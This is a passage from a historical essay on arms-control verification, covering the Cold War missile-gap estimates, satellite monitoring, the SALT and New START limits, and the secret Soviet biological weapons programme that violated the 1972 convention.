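
The United States probably had years to respond, provided that an early Soviet test gave warning. Truman's advisers had no such estimate.

A few dozen scientists, officers and officials did the planning in secret. The Fermi–Rabi annex presented the government with the option of a mutual test ban, but nobody turned it into a proposal that Truman could accept or reject.

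## American and Soviet missiles: from the missile gap to limits checked by satellite

By 1957 the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs and were competing over how to deliver them. That August the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. In October a similar rocket put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. American intelligence could detect the test flights but could not see whether the Soviet Union was building launch sites, and for four years it greatly overestimated how many there were. In 1972 the two governments nevertheless agreed to limit their missiles, under agreements that did not provide for inspectors.

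### Reasoning from factories

The first major estimate after Sputnik was the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), which the civilian and military intelligence agencies wrote together. It predicted that the Soviet Union would have ten missiles some time between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and could have 100 about a year later and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. The evidence was largely four launches from a new test range, two of which had carried satellites. The agencies admitted that they had no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was preparing to produce the missile in quantity.

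The drafters reached the figure of 500 missiles by assuming a programme and asking whether the Soviet economy could carry it out. Soviet industry had the necessary skills and plants, and they believed the missile was a major Soviet objective, so they expected Moscow to find the resources. They assumed output would rise from six or seven missiles a month to 40 over 10 to 14 months. Testing and training would use up some missiles, so putting 500 at launch sites might mean building 700. If output climbed steadily for a year, the factories would make about 280 missiles in that year and the other 420 in the following ten and a half months. The drafters estimated that the missiles and launch sites together would cost $2.2 billion to $3.5 billion, which they judged the Soviet economy could bear.

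The estimate was careful, but it showed only what the Soviet Union could do. The drafters said they had picked the figure of 500 arbitrarily and had no evidence of a Soviet plan to build that many. The next year's estimate, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian as *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, repeated the warning in a footnote. The public debate mostly left out these warnings. According to a 1968 internal review in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), both defenders and critics of the Eisenhower administration used the estimates to compare Soviet capabilities with planned American programmes.

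By early 1960 the agencies had begun to lower their figures. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), traces the change to the findings of a panel of American missile experts. The panel had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet test flights by July 1959, but there had been only 15 when it met that August, so it concluded that the pace was "deliberate" and that there was no crash programme. The new estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, in the Office of the Historian's collection, also counted launchers, because a missile without one cannot be fired. Its projections still depended on assumptions about factory output, with the low figure based on one plant and the high figure on two.

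The table compares the main estimates with the numbers American intelligence later established. The first two rows show missiles the Soviet Union could have had, and the others show launchers.

| Estimate | For mid-1961 | Air Force view | For mid-1963 | Air Force view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 100 to 500 | – | – | – |
| 1958 | 100 to 500 | – | – | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
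| August 1960 (CIA view) | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
| **Actual launchers** | **4** | | **91** | |

### Evidence that should have been there

The CIA analysts Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow were puzzled because they had plenty of evidence that the Soviet Union was testing missiles but none that it was deploying them. The U-2 spy plane had not covered large parts of the country, so launch sites could have been hidden there. But Proctor and Inlow had asked American contractors what deploying such missiles required, and inferred that a force of 500 would occupy up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. It was hard to believe that work on this scale would leave no trace. In April 1960 a working group finished checking about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only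 the test range.

In a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* (Office of the Historian), the Army's intelligence chief rightly argued that the failure to find launch sites was significant evidence, and that dismissing it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". Most of his colleagues reasoned that the lack of firm evidence did not rule out deployment.

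Bird and Bird note in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA retrospective, that these projections affected each service's share of the defence budget. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy gave the lowest. Self-interest can't fully explain the differences, since the State Department also leaned high and had no missiles to buy. Even the Army and Navy expected 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, more than twice the actual number. British analysts, using much the same raw intelligence, came closer on ICBMs but did poorly on shorter-range missiles. This suggests that the analysts' assumptions mattered a good deal.

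Soviet leaders encouraged the mistaken belief in a missile gap. In February 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and CIA papers that year accepted this as fact. The bluff may have made the Soviet Union look stronger for a time, but it also gave Americans a reason to build more missiles.

### What the satellites changed

Photographs that show no missiles are stronger evidence when they cover more of the country. On May 1, 1960, Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on its way to two suspected sites, which ended the flights. In August, the secret American satellite programme Corona returned its first film capsule. According to Bird and Bird, that one mission produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. The first pictures showed no ICBM site, but a mission in December photographed one, and sharper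 pictures the next summer made it possible to identify two launch complexes.

Other intelligence supported the satellite evidence against the missile gap. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the CIA and the British, said in the spring of 1961 that the gap was a hoax. In October 1960, a missile had exploded at the test range, killing the commander of the Soviet rocket forces. Analysts gradually worked out that it was a new model, which weakened their assumption that the first model, the SS-6, would be widely deployed. The SS-6 used a fuel that could not stay in the missile for long, and it needed enormous support facilities.

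On September 21, 1961, U.S. intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), from the Office of the Historian, concludes that Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of the first model while they developed a better one. The agencies believed they now had good photographic coverage of more than half of the area where launch sites were most likely. The photographs also strongly supported earlier estimates of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could not reach the United States. Most of these launchers were within range of Europe.

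### Why the American build-up went on

John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the charge that Eisenhower had let the Soviet Union get ahead in missiles. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, recalled in an interview held by the National Security Archive that he and his deputy spent their first three weeks measuring the gap and found it was in America's favour. The United States had put its first ICBM into service in September 1959. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the first Soviet one followed in January 1960.

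Yet two days after the corrected estimate, McNamara asked Kennedy for more missiles in *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces 1963-1967* (1961, National Security Archive copy). *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 21* lists the main items for a single year's budget, including 100 Minuteman ICBMs in protected silos, 50 mobile Minutemen and six Polaris missile submarines. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines.

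Earlier decisions explain some of this. After Sputnik, Washington started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. McNamara had sent the services a draft of his recommendations in August. But Kennedy's government also sought to expand what it had inherited, asking Congress in March 1961 for money to double Minuteman production capacity.

The services also wanted more than they got. LeMay (1961), in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18*, protested as head of the Air Force that some of the proposed purchases were well below what the services had recommended, so McNamara was resisting pressure as well as giving in to it. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* attributes much of the build-up to political bargaining. Kennedy had promised to close the missile gap and would have found it awkward to cut the programme on learning that there wasn't one.

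The remaining explanation is fear of what the Soviet Union might build next. According to the September estimate, the Soviet Union could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963. The Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* describes how McNamara's planners used both the high and low ends of the intelligence estimates to calculate what forces could absorb a first blow and still destroy the attacker. A smaller Soviet force ought to have reduced that requirement, because fewer American missiles would be lost. But a Minuteman ordered in 1961 would face the Soviet force of the mid-1960s, which satellites could not yet photograph. McNamara (1967) gave much the same account in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech. He said that the United States had insured itself against a Soviet build-up that was only theoretically possible, and that with better information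 about Soviet plans it would not have needed so large an arsenal.

This is probably the best explanation of why the correction made so little difference, but it doesn't justify the whole build-up. According to the September estimate, a Soviet programme on that scale would also require a lot of construction first, which the United States expected to detect. Washington therefore had time to respond, and Lemnitzer (1961), in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, August 7*, came close to describing how to use it. As chairman of the Joint Chiefs, he stressed that Minuteman production could expand quickly and that the country should keep the capacity to expand it. A government relying only on that argument could have kept the production line open, bought slowly and watched. Politics and pressure from the services probably account for much of the difference between that approach and the actual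 build-up.

The Soviet Union eventually built missiles on the scale that American planners had feared. A declassified estimate, available from The Black Vault, gives it 1,527 ICBM launchers on October 1, 1972. It had 91 in mid-1963, so it added about 155 a year. This growth doesn't vindicate the forecasts of the 1950s, because most of the launchers came after the United States had built or ordered a thousand of its own. It is hard to say how far the American build-up caused the Soviet one, since Soviet leaders also remembered having to withdraw their missiles from Cuba in 1962.

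### The 1972 agreements

By then the United States could count individual Soviet launchers. A CIA memorandum (1970) reports that it had used satellites to find 215 new Soviet silos in the year to March 1970 and could identify which of three missile types each was for. Silos took well over a year to build, so satellites could find them before they were ready for use. The CIA's *About CORONA* credits the satellite programme with giving the United States the confidence to pursue arms control.

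President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on May 26, 1972, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences, because a state that faces interceptors has a reason to build more warheads to overwhelm them. The Interim Agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years.

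| What the agreements counted | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ICBM launchers, including those under construction | 1,054 | about 1,600 |
| Launchers on submarines (maximum) | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines (maximum) | 44 | 62 |
| Launchers for missile defence | 200, at two sites | 200, at two sites |

A 1974 protocol reduced the defensive sites to one for each country. The freeze didn't cover bombers, in which the United States had a large lead, or limit the number of warheads.

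Under both agreements, each party would use its own national technical means to verify the other's compliance. Each promised not to interfere with the other's means or impede them through deliberate concealment. Neither text mentioned satellites, the most important of these means, and the United States did not officially admit to photographing other countries from space until 1978. The Soviet Union had demanded a ban on spying from orbit in 1962, but dropped the demand once it had reconnaissance satellites of its own.

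The trade-off between transparency and security was mild here because satellites were already taking the pictures, so a treaty that relied on them revealed little new to the other side. The ban on concealment also made cheating easier to judge, since covering a silo was now a violation regardless of what was inside.

### The warheads inside

A *multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle*, or MIRV, is one of several warheads that a single missile carries and releases towards different targets. The American Minuteman III, which entered service in 1970, carried three. Satellites could count launchers but not the warheads on each missile, because a silo looks the same from above whether its missile carries one warhead or three. Counting AI chips would similarly not reveal what they were computing.

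The clearest opportunity to stop MIRVs came before the first successful tests, as with the hydrogen bomb. Radars and listening posts could track a missile in flight and detect the release of several warheads, so a ban on flight tests would have needed few or no inspectors. The United States began testing MIRVs in August 1968. In April 1970 it proposed a ban on testing and deployment that included inspection on Soviet territory, which Moscow was almost certain to reject. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing. Satellites could not have checked a ban on production, and continued testing would have let Soviet engineers catch up. The talks then moved on to launchers.

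The Interim Agreement therefore capped launchers while the number of warheads rose. The United States put ten-warhead missiles into 496 submarine launch tubes, which could then carry 4,960 warheads without adding launchers. The Soviet Union tested its first MIRVs in 1973 and later put ten warheads on each of 308 very large ICBMs. In 1972 the United States had about 5,700 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 2,500. In September 1990 they declared 10,563 and 10,271 in a data exchange for a new treaty, under rules that undercounted the weapons on bombers.

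MIRVs also increased the advantage of striking first. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying a silo. If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses two missiles to destroy one. If every missile carries ten, the attacker can use one missile to destroy five, which carry 50 warheads. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American side of the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through what a world with MIRVs would mean.

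Negotiators later found partial substitutes for looking inside missiles. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which the United States never ratified, counted every missile of a type as carrying MIRVs once that type had been tested with them. The rule relied on flight tests, which sensors could observe, because they could not detect whether a deployed missile carried MIRVs.

### Inspectors, and the end of the limits

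Inspection on the ground began with the INF Treaty of 1987, under which the two sides destroyed 2,692 shorter-range missiles by 1991. The START treaty of 1991 then allowed inspectors to check how many warheads a missile carried, and New START, signed in 2010, continued the practice. Inspectors chose a missile at a base, and their hosts showed them its opened front section with the warheads under covers. The inspectors could count the covered objects without learning how the warheads worked.

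New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the *Los Angeles Times* in *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying that Russia could not admit American inspectors while NATO sought its defeat in Ukraine, but he promised to keep to the limits. Russia also stopped the required data exchanges, as Fox News reported in *No limits, no inspections* (2026). For the treaty's last three years, therefore, each side said it was keeping to the limits, and each had to judge the other's claim mainly from outside the other's territory.

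New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the American and Russian arsenals without binding limits for the first time in over 50 years. Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if Washington did the same, but President Donald Trump did not take up the offer. Trump called the treaty a "bad deal" and wanted a new one that included China, whose arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. China refused to take part, and Russia has said any wider agreement should cover Britain and France.

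For a day or so, a replacement for the treaty seemed possible. The *Los Angeles Times*, in *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had agreed that talks should start soon. The two countries also agreed to restore high-level military contacts, suspended in 2021. The Kremlin's spokesman, asked about a report that both sides might informally keep to the old limits for six months, said any extension would have to be formal.

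Six months later, in August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant quoted a source in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) who said that no dialogue was under way and that Moscow saw no point in offering further initiatives. Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026) reported that Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva had told the state news agency in July that Washington let the treaty lapse because it was ready to use its "breakaway nuclear capability". This probably means the stored warheads that the United States could put back on its missiles. Russia has such a reserve too. Fox News reports that each country has roughly 4,000 warheads, about 1,700 of them deployed.

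Those reserves are now the most likely source of a quick increase in deployed warheads. Loading a second or third warhead onto an existing missile requires no new silo, and satellites can detect it little better than they could in 1972. New START had also repeated the promise not to interfere with satellites and other technical means of verifying the treaty, and that commitment lapsed when the treaty did.

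### The four questions

Each side wanted enough missiles to deter the other and feared falling so far behind that its rival might strike first or make threats. MIRVs had the added advantage of letting a state threaten more targets without exceeding the agreed number of launchers.

Before 1960 the United States could observe Soviet missile tests but not deployments, while Soviet officials could learn a good deal about American missiles from open sources. Satellites later let both countries count each other's launchers. Only inspectors could reliably count the warheads on the missiles, and neither the United States nor Russia has admitted the other's inspectors since 2020.

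New silos gave a rival a year or more of warning, but extra warheads on existing missiles can give much less, or none.

Intelligence analysts, service staffs and McNamara's civilian planners compared the force the United States was about to buy with one the Soviet Union might build later. Learning that the current Soviet force was tiny therefore changed their recommendations very little.

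## The Soviet biological weapons programme: a ban broken in secret

Biological weapons use living organisms, or poisons that organisms make, to cause disease in people, livestock or crops. On April 10, 1972, about six weeks before they agreed to limit their missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. The treaty provided for no inspections, and satellites could not replace them, because a weapons laboratory looks much like any other from above. A few months before signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. The work continued in secret for about twenty years, and the security police told the scientists that the Americans were doing the same.

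### An American renunciation

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. He asked for nothing in return. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), written testimony to Congress by a historian of the subject, calls the decision "highly unusual and unanticipated".

Nixon's advisers doubted that the weapons had much military value. Diseases take days to work, depend on the weather and may spread to the attacker's own side, and the United States could already answer any attack with nuclear weapons. The advisers also feared that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The worry about imitation was well founded, but the main imitator was the Soviet Union. Leitenberg finds that virtually every line of Soviet research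 after 1972 followed work already visible in the American programme before 1969. The Pentagon had carelessly published technical reports that Soviet scientists apparently copied.

In 1949, most of Oppenheimer's committee argued that a country with an adequate reply to the hydrogen bomb could forgo the weapon even if its rivals built it, and lose little. Nixon later accepted much the same argument about biological weapons. The United States destroyed its stocks in the early 1970s, with American and foreign reporters watching, and converted the factories and laboratories to other uses.

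### A ban on purposes

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, which diplomats had until then always discussed together with chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. The two powers removed the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site verification.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. It allows them to keep dangerous organisms for protective and other peaceful purposes, so a vaccine institute may legally hold the same cultures as a weapons institute. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

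Washington probably saw little reason to insist on more, since it had decided that the weapons were nearly useless. The detection game from the first section shows the danger in that reasoning. Joint restraint was worth 3 to each state and getting caught was worth 2. Let undetected cheating be worth *G*. Restraint then pays when

3 ≥ *G*(1 − *d*) + 2*d*,

where *d* is the chance of detection in time. If *d* is only 1/10, *G* can be no more than about 3.1. So a ban with hardly any checks holds only if both governments think that being the only one with the weapon is barely better than nobody having it. The American government more or less thought so. It did not know what the Soviet General Staff thought.

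### Who wanted the Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the programme was in decline. Many senior officers believed that nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Soviet biology was also behind, because Stalin and Khrushchev had both supported the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and most Soviet microbiologists had never learned genetics properly.

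*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes the revival mainly to two men. One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and rising Communist Party member who advised the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. He saw that Western scientists were learning to alter genes and that his own country was falling further behind. He is said, perhaps apocryphally, to have complained that nobody would fund ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". A defector said friends had told him that in 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov wrote to the party's Central Committee urging a biological weapons programme on the scale of the atomic bomb programme.

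The other man was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme and had to defend it against colleagues who thought it a waste of money. Ovchinnikov gave him a reason to expand it. If genetic engineering could produce new weapons, the Americans were presumably working on them already, and the Soviet military was used to copying American technology.

Hardly anyone in the Soviet system was in a position to object. Leonid Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions and left them to the defence ministry. The General Staff defined the threats to the country and chose the weapons to meet them, and the Politburo did not seriously challenge it. Only a handful of officials were cleared to know about biological weapons, so a diplomat who might have pointed out that the country was about to sign a treaty against them would probably not have known about the programme.

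Leitenberg writes that the Central Committee approved the expansion at the very end of 1971, while Zilinskas places the decision between 1969 and 1971. Both dates fall before the signing of the convention, so the treaty's weakness can't have prompted the expansion, though it did make the expansion easier to continue.

Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, which appeared to be civilian but answered to a directorate of the General Staff. The Soviet Union already had a large industry growing microbes for medicines and food supplements, which gave Biopreparat a plausible cover. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, told Congress in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* (Alibek, 1998) that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities, and that the whole programme employed more than 60,000 people. The fullest history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg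 and Zilinskas, 2012), puts the total at 65,000. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities across Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, health and agriculture, so Alibek's figure for Biopreparat alone may include smaller sites.

The programme's purpose is less clear. The delivery systems could not reach the continental United States, and Leitenberg found no evidence of the germ-carrying intercontinental missile described by other writers. He concludes that the targets must have been in Europe and China. Some of the scientists thought the main target was China, whose army could draw on a far larger population. Others had heard that the weapons were meant for use against the survivors of a nuclear war. None of them had the clearance to know, and every Soviet military document from the period remains classified. The American decision is much better documented, and the National Security Archive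 (2001) has published key papers on it.

The Soviet Union denied having biological weapons, so the programme could not deter anyone and offered an advantage only if war came. In the meantime it mainly benefited Soviet biologists, who got laboratories and money, and Smirnov, who headed the new directorate that the General Staff created to run it.

### What Soviet officials believed about the United States

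Biopreparat's scientists had to attend briefings where officers of the KGB, the Soviet security police, told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Some found the briefings crude. Others probably believed the claim, since they had little other information. Their bosses had seen at least some evidence against it. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation to former American weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre. He complained afterwards that the visit had been superficial.

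The Soviet theory was that the Americans had closed their military laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies. No visit to a closed laboratory could disprove this, and American publications seemed to support it. In 1970 an American army journal led with an article about engineered weapons. Such an article in a Soviet journal would normally have signalled official approval, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet readers assumed the same of American journals.

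From 1965 the FBI and the US Army also fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. One channel was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general who worked for the Americans. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the Army used a double agent to pass on the false claim that the United States was continuing a secret offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) asked whether American intelligence had been too clever.

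The effect of the American deception is disputed, and the historian Leitenberg's own statements about it differ. In 2012, he and Zilinskas wrote that the false belief in an American programme "may have led to" a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the convention. He had interviewed former officials and scientists, and he noted that the American messages never appear in Central Committee papers and that Soviet intelligence never found a possible site for the supposed programme.

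The two statements can both be true, since one concerns a single part of the programme and the other concerns the decision to have a programme at all. But the papers Leitenberg cites date from 1986 to 1992, so what they leave out is weak evidence about a decision made fifteen years earlier. The timing is also consistent with an influence, since the false messages ran from late 1969 to mid-1971, when Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were making their case. Zilinskas, writing in 2016, thinks intelligence about an American programme would have helped them win over doubters on the General Staff, who would have found it hard to dispute.

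The Soviet response to good evidence of American restraint is a better test. If Soviet officials had wanted a world without these weapons and armed only because they distrusted the Americans, that evidence should have changed their policy. The Los Angeles Times article *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* describes a visit by Alibek and other Soviet experts on December 11, 1991 to Fort Detrick, the old centre of the American programme. Alibek later said the trip convinced him that the American programme no longer existed, but his superiors continued theirs. By then the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and there were internal reasons to continue it, so this evidence isn't decisive about 1971. It does suggest that distrust was at most one motive, and a convenient one for people who had others. American agencies made a harmful mistake when they encouraged that distrust.

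### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, and killed at least 68 people. A military biological facility stood just upwind of the affected neighbourhood. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten tainted meat.

Western governments suspected an accident at a weapons plant but could not prove it. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and people can catch it from infected meat, so some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible well into the 1980s. Satellites could photograph a suspicious silo repeatedly, but the evidence in Sverdlovsk was in hospital records and graves that foreigners could not see.

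Ten years after the outbreak, Soviet officials were still arguing over how to explain it. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) summarises their internal papers. A December 1989 memorandum records a high-level decision to keep blaming natural causes. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that the outbreak was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that an exchange would contradict the claim that the Soviet Union had never had biological weapons. The next day a deputy foreign minister withdrew the suggestion, calling it unfortunate wording. He had sent the draft to only 15 people, but two party officials complained that he had no right to disclose such matters.

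Outsiders were able to investigate after the Soviet Union collapsed. A Kremlin adviser wrote to the head of the region to introduce an American team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had campaigned against biological weapons since the 1960s (Yablokov, 1992). The team worked out where the victims had been in early April 1979 and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound, a pattern that tainted meat would not have produced.

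Russian officers kept denying it. In 1998 Valentin Yevstigneev, the general who headed the programme's military side until 1992, told the newspaper *Izvestiya* that professionals laughed at the story of a leak. He said his own computer analysis had favoured sabotage by someone who wanted to compromise the institute. He also suggested that a foreign military laboratory had created AIDS. *Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021* (2021), from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, dates a revival of old Soviet accusations against the United States to that interview.

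### Detection without much response

The West learned the scale of the programme from people who had worked in it. In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. That underestimate had lasted nearly eighteen years. An overestimate of Soviet missiles thirty years earlier had been wrong by a similar factor, but satellites had corrected it within about four years.

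Alibek followed in 1992. The *Los Angeles Times* has raised doubts about his reliability, and he had an interest in making the threat sound large. But his figures for the programme's size are close to those of historians who interviewed many of his former colleagues.

As Ikle warned, detecting a violation is not enough, and Pasechnik's information reached Washington at a bad time to act on it. The Berlin Wall fell on November 9, 1989, and when President George H. W. Bush met Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta in December, the future of Germany mattered more, and Bush did not raise the biological weapons programme. The American and British ambassadors protested formally but in private, on May 14, 1990, according to Hoffman, or in mid-March, according to Leitenberg.

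The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent Gorbachev a letter giving a misleading history of the programme. Hoffman notes that Soviet officials were lying to each other as well as to foreigners. How much Gorbachev knew before then is uncertain. Leitenberg writes that the Politburo had discussed the weapons since 1986 and that its papers prove Gorbachev knew the programme was illegal. Hoffman considers Gorbachev's role before the letter unclear.

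That week the American secretary of state, James Baker, raised the matter during a sightseeing trip with the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, who said he doubted it but would check. In late July a group of officials met in Zaikov's office to draft Shevardnadze's reply. On August 1 Shevardnadze told Baker that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. Western leaders and diplomats raised the issue up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. Washington had publicly accused Moscow of breaking the convention since 1984, but the two Western governments kept Pasechnik's evidence and their protests private. They also imposed no serious penalty, presumably because they wanted Gorbachev to survive.

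### The visits that stopped at the military gates

The pressure produced some access. American and British experts first toured Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and came away more suspicious. Alibek, who was still helping to run the organisation, says the Soviet side hid the evidence as well as it could.

Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered it to stop. Russian diplomats told the United Nations that all offensive work had ended on the day of his decree. The American and British foreign ministers did not believe it. In August they wrote privately to their Russian colleague that they were "very concerned", according to The Spectator (1993). Yeltsin had promised to dismiss the officers who ran the programme but had left them in their posts.

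In September 1992 the three governments signed a statement under which Russia would open its military biological sites. The arrangement was meant to be reciprocal, and Russian teams visited Western pharmaceutical plants, but talks on the military sites lasted from 1993 to 1996 and ended without a single visit. American and European programmes had more success by paying to convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry laboratories to civilian work, since the people who came with the funds could see what the laboratories were doing. Leitenberg considers those sites to have been legitimate since then. The defence ministry's three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders when he testified in 2014, and after Vladimir Putin took power Russia returned to saying that Soviet work had been purely defensive.

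### Why laboratories are hard to check

Inspectors can count the missiles at a base, but they cannot easily tell whether a laboratory is working on weapons. The tanks that grow microbes for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and scientists who study how a disease overcomes the body's defences may be trying to prevent the disease or to make it worse. In the late 1990s, Alibek read Russian research papers that resembled the work he had once supervised. He conceded that each could be justified as defence and that he could not be certain of their purpose.

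Even the discovery of a weapon may not show whether a programme is offensive or defensive. Yevstigneev admitted that his institute had built copies of small American germ bombs, but said it needed them to learn how to recognise an attack. Several large Soviet plants held no weapons in peacetime, but did other work and stood ready to begin mass production within a year of an order. Inspections are badly suited to catching this form of breakout, because an inspector could have walked through one of these plants and seen nothing forbidden when the violation lay in its intended use.

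Thorough inspections also expose sensitive information. Drug companies fear for their trade secrets, and a defence laboratory's records show which diseases a country's soldiers cannot yet resist. The transparency–security trade-off is severe here, because inspectors who see less of a factory also learn less about its purpose.

Governments nevertheless tried to add inspections to the convention. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol under which states would declare relevant facilities, accept visits to some of them and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the administration of George W. Bush rejected the draft, arguing that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk. Other governments had also objected to parts of the text, but it was the American refusal that ended the talks.

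Both American objections had some basis. The Soviet record suggests that a state with enough warning can clean a laboratory before visitors arrive. Yet the 1991 visits left Western experts more suspicious, despite the cover-up. Supporters of the protocol could fairly say that it only had to make cheating riskier, and that a small chance of exposure was better than almost none. But a small added risk deters only a state that isn't very tempted to cheat, and it would probably not have deterred the Soviet General Staff in 1971.

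### Verification in 2026

The convention now has 189 parties, but as of November 2026 it still had no independent body able to check compliance, according to Prior's *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026). The parties' only regular exchange of information is through voluntary annual declarations, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026). In 2022 the parties set up a working group whose subjects included verification. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the United Nations that the United States would pioneer an AI system to verify the ban.

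Recent work has focused on more modest steps. *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026) describes discussions held by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, on scientific advice and practical tools for the convention. UNIDIR's researchers also want any new measures to cover a wider range of threats, including attacks on farming and threats that AI makes possible (Khotcholava, 2026, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*). Scientific advice could help governments agree on what to look for, but it would not give anyone access to closed military laboratories.

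Accusations are as hard to settle as they were in the 1970s. On April 9, 2026, Dmitri Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and NATO of breaking the convention through more than 300 medical laboratories in Asia, Africa and Europe, where he said scientists were using AI to develop dangerous organisms faster. He offered no documented evidence. Like the old Soviet claim about universities and drug companies, the accusation concerns civilian laboratories that could in principle be doing weapons work, and no international inspectorate exists to check them.

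### The four questions

The United States decided it had little to gain from biological weapons. Soviet planners hoped for an advantage in a war with NATO or China, while the scientists and officers who promoted the programme gained money and influence in peacetime.

The Soviet Union saw the Americans dismantle their programme but could not rule out a hidden one, and American agencies had deliberately told it that one existed. Western governments saw an unexplained outbreak and some suspicious buildings, but greatly underestimated the Soviet programme until Pasechnik defected.

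Standby plants could have begun mass production within a year of an order, probably without being detected. Western governments would have had little time to prepare medical defences, though they could still have threatened nuclear retaliation.

The small group of Soviet scientists and generals who planned the programme also judged that the Americans were cheating. Almost nobody outside the group knew enough to question that judgement.

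## Autonomous weapons: the American and Chinese build-up and the talks on limits

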